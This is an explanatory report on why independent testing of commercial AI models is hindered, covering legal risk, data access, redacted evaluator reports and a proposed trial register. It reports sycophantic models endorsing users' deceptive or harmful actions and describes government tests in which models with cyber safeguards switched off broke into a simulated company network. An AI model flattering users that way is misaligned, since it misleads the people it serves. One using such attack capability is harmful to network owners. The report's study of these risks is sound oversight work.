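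In 2025, the same coalition published a broader report on technology research, announced in *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*. According to TechBullion, 85% of respondents called funding their greatest constraint and 60% faced barriers to accessing data. Nearly 70% reported personal or professional risks, but that figure combines legal threats with harassment and surveillance. The coalition campaigns for the researchers it surveys, so it has an interest in showing that they face problems.

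The main evidence of a chilling effect on AI testing itself is still the testimony that Longpre and colleagues collected in 2024. The Copyright Office found little concrete evidence that year that section 1201 had stopped anyone. Meanwhile, outsiders keep publishing flaws in commercial models. Longpre and colleagues already cited about 20 such papers, on subjects from persuasion attacks to weaknesses in image generators. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent one, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. Cheng's team found that leading models approved of users' actions more often than human reviewers did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. They also found that a single flattering exchange left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel.

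These papers show that outside testing continues, but counting them cannot show how much research was dropped or narrowed. Suppose researchers plan 100 evaluations in a year, drop 20, and publish the other 80 after narrowing 30 of them. They carried out only 50 as planned, but a publication count would show 80 studies and no sign that any were hindered. If they had published 60 the year before, the field would seem to have grown by a third.

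Reading the papers would not help much, because a team that gave up on testing images and tested only text will usually publish a paper about text as if that had always been the plan.

Even the number of dropped studies would not show how many the barriers prevented, because researchers also drop projects for ordinary reasons, such as a student leaving or a dull first result. If researchers dropped 20 studies but would have dropped 15 of them anyway, the barriers prevented five.

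### Narrower evaluations

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues observed that most outside red teaming focused on models from Meta and OpenAI. Testers could use Meta's Llama without an account that a company could close, while OpenAI's models were powerful, widely used and available through an API. Fear of suspension therefore explains some of this focus, but testers also had good scientific reasons to choose models that millions of people use.

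The health chatbot study is a more specific case, because it describes a test that a team could not run properly. Gorijavolu and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots give different medical guidance to different people. They built simulated users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned standard questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into conversations. They were looking in particular for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users instead of correcting them. In June 2026 they reported that no reliable independent method for this yet existed, and described five barriers:

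- **Questions.** Factual questions got stable answers. Sycophancy may appear only over a longer conversation, for example when a patient keeps playing down chest pain.
- **Simulated users.** Chatbot websites do not disclose whether location, cookies, earlier chats or subscription level affect an answer, and researchers cannot always reset a session to a clean start. If two accounts get different answers, outsiders may be unable to tell why.
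- **Running the test.** Terms of service, limits on the number of requests and software that detects bots all restrict large-scale testing through a browser.
- **Judging the answers.** An accurate answer can still reassure a patient too much. If researchers use another AI model as the judge, it may share the tested model's preference for agreeable answers.
- **Change over time.** Companies update their chatbots without traceable version numbers, so another team cannot reliably repeat the test.

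An API makes automated testing easier, but its responses may differ from what patients see. The public website can add memory of earlier conversations, information from cookies, product-specific safety filters, and a hidden choice of which model answers. Suppose a patient told a chatbot last month that she distrusts doctors. That history might affect the website's answer when she asks about a lump, but an API test would include it only if the researchers supplied it. They could accurately report that the model treated everyone alike in their tests and miss differences in how the website treats patients.

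The paper is short and does not report how many conversations, blocked requests or closed accounts there were. Its warning about account closures and lawsuits comes from earlier work on web scraping. Two of the five barriers, writing the questions and judging the answers, would remain even if every company cooperated. Contract terms are part of one barrier, but the undisclosed signals and missing version numbers are at least as important, and only the companies can disclose them.

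A much larger study shows which subjects outsiders can cover without a company's help. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined reporting on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The researchers compared 186 reports that developers released with their models against 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored the detail from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the evaluators did. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

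Part of that difference comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party evaluations subject by subject and, apart from leaderboards, kept mainly peer-reviewed work, so a third-party source with nothing on the subject was unlikely to be included. A developer's report, by contrast, scored zero on every subject it left out. The scores measure only how much detail a report gives, not whether its methods were sound. Some of the researchers disclose that they had contributed to models or evaluations in the study.

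The gaps in third-party coverage are more informative than the averages. Third parties studied bias, offensive content and unequal performance thoroughly, which they can do by sending a model questions. They published very little on the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, which only 8% of developers' reports covered. An outsider cannot find out how many labellers a company hired, or how much computing power it used, unless the company or its suppliers release the records.

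Developers have also become less forthcoming. Their reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. In one of Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with developers' staff, a participant said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies therefore reported nothing. Another participant said companies downplayed bias because of the political climate. When companies report less, the public depends more on outsiders, who cannot measure some of these effects.

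Government testers can answer questions that most universities cannot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute ran three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

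A university with an ordinary account would have had to test the models with the safeguards on. If a model had refused to attack the network, the team would have learned something about the safeguards but not whether the model was capable of the attack. A university's test could not have discovered how capable the models were, but it would have complemented the institute's results, which do not reflect performance in public use.

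### Later evaluations

Evidence of delay is scarce because papers seldom mention when their authors first wanted to start. Longpre and colleagues report that some AI researchers waited to see what happened to other testers, but they don't say how many waited or for how long. The best figure is the 47 stalled projects in the survey of people who study X, but those researchers had lost access to data that AI testers do not need.

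Delay can do more damage in AI than in most fields. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. A university paper that spends six months in peer review may describe a chatbot that is no longer available. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers who share non-public information can substantially influence when an assessment takes place.

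Deeper access does not guarantee speed either. On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of whether Anthropic's models posed a risk by automating research, but it covered the models as of 15 July. Few universities could have done the work faster, because METR relied on a private version of Anthropic's August report.

### Less candid publication

Some AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they showed sensitive findings only to close contacts. When this happens, others cannot easily reproduce the work and the public does not learn about the flaws. These accounts do not show how common the practice is.

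METR's 2026 work provides a much better record, because METR tells readers when a company could remove material from its reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

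In May, METR (2026) showed that an evaluator with access to a company's private material can still criticise the company. It reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

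A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and its feedback led to only minor changes and did not alter the review's conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but if a company does veto a review, the public may never learn that the review existed.

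The deepest access given to outside evaluators so far led to the most heavily redacted report. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions in full, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, so readers at least know that they cannot check the reasoning.

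The same access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which a university team would not have seen, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

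Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this kind of arrangement. The company argues that some information would help malicious actors or competitors if published, so evaluators should see it and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks. It names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators and Hugging Face as a possible one, none of which is a university.

A university team using ordinary accounts sees much less of the company, but normally no contract gives the company a right to edit the paper. The team may still leave things out, and readers could judge its candour more easily if academics followed METR's example and stated what they had left out and who had asked them to.

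### Law, access, staff and money

In the best-documented cases, legal barriers account for only a small part of what outside evaluators could not do. The last column of the table is an estimate of how much a company's promise not to sue would have helped.

| Case | What limited outsiders | Effect of a promise not to sue |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of X | The loss of free data, high prices and fear of lawsuits | Less fear, but the same prices |
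| Health chatbots | Restrictions on automated testing, undisclosed signals and untraceable updates | Less risk in breaking the terms, but no new information |
| Social impacts of AI | Developers' unpublished records | Almost none |
| Zero Energy | Models without safeguards, and months of expert work | Almost none |
| METR's work at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | Almost none |

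Staff can cost far more than computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, but Faisal reports that experts had spent five months building that network with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. If three people had worked on it full time, a university would have had to pay 15 months of salary before testing a model.

METR's project at Anthropic took less staff time. Two and a half people worked on it for 11 weeks, which is about half a year's work for one person. A university could fund a project of that size with an ordinary research grant, but it would still need the company to open its records and let its staff talk. This fits Adan and colleagues' argument that evaluators' independence depends on who controls access.

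The table may understate the effect of law. A researcher who fears a lawsuit can abandon an idea before asking anyone for anything, which leaves no record, whereas a company's refusal can be documented with an email. The table's cases are also unusual. A standard university audit needs only an API account and a few thousand dollars, so lack of access and money is less of an obstacle. The terms of service and the fear of suspension may matter more for such audits, even though few suspensions of AI researchers are known.

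### A study that could settle it

A register of planned evaluations would reveal much of what is missing from publication counts. In medicine, registers of clinical trials let readers see which trials never reported their results. AI researchers would register each plan before approaching a provider, contracts office or ethics board, and would record the model, the question, the intended attacks, the budget and the starting date. Every three months they would report any changes and choose a reason from a fixed list, such as a legal threat, an unsigned contract, a closed account, a replaced model, lack of money or loss of interest. In the invented example, the register would show the 20 dropped studies, the 30 narrowed ones and the reasons for each.

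The register would need strong confidentiality because an entry could amount to a written plan to break a provider's terms. A provider that saw it could close the researchers' account or adjust the model before the test. The host could keep entries sealed until publication, or for two years if the researchers published nothing, but it might have to resist a court order for the records. The most frightened researchers might still not register. A yearly survey of randomly chosen AI researchers, including people who have never tested a commercial model, could find some of the abandoned ideas that the register missed.

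A comparison of providers before and after they adopt a safe harbor such as HackerOne's would have to allow for other changes. Suppose researchers publish 40 studies of a provider's models in the year before it adopts one and 60 in the year after. If studies of similar providers without a safe harbor rose from 40 to 50 over the same period, the safe harbor might explain only 10 of the 20 extra studies. Even this estimate could mislead, because Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators concentrate on the most prominent models, and a provider might release a very popular one in the same year. Companies that adopt a safe harbor may also be friendlier to researchers in other ways.

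An experiment would avoid most of these problems. A provider and a research funder could recruit 200 teams that had already registered plans to test the provider's models, and randomly assign them to four groups of 50. One group would get a written promise that the provider would not sue. Another would get a guaranteed account and enough credits for a year. A third would get both, and the fourth would work under the usual terms. After 18 months, reviewers who did not know which group each team was in could compare the teams' papers with their original plans and score the papers for scope, delay and candour.

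If the promise alone made little difference but the accounts and credits did, access and money would be the main obstacles. If the promise alone helped many teams finish what they had planned, fear of the law would be holding back more research than the documented cases suggest. The funder should hold the data and publish the results, because the provider would have an interest in the answer. The experiment would miss anyone too frightened to register, and it would measure the value of internal records or of models without safeguards only if the provider also gave those to some teams.
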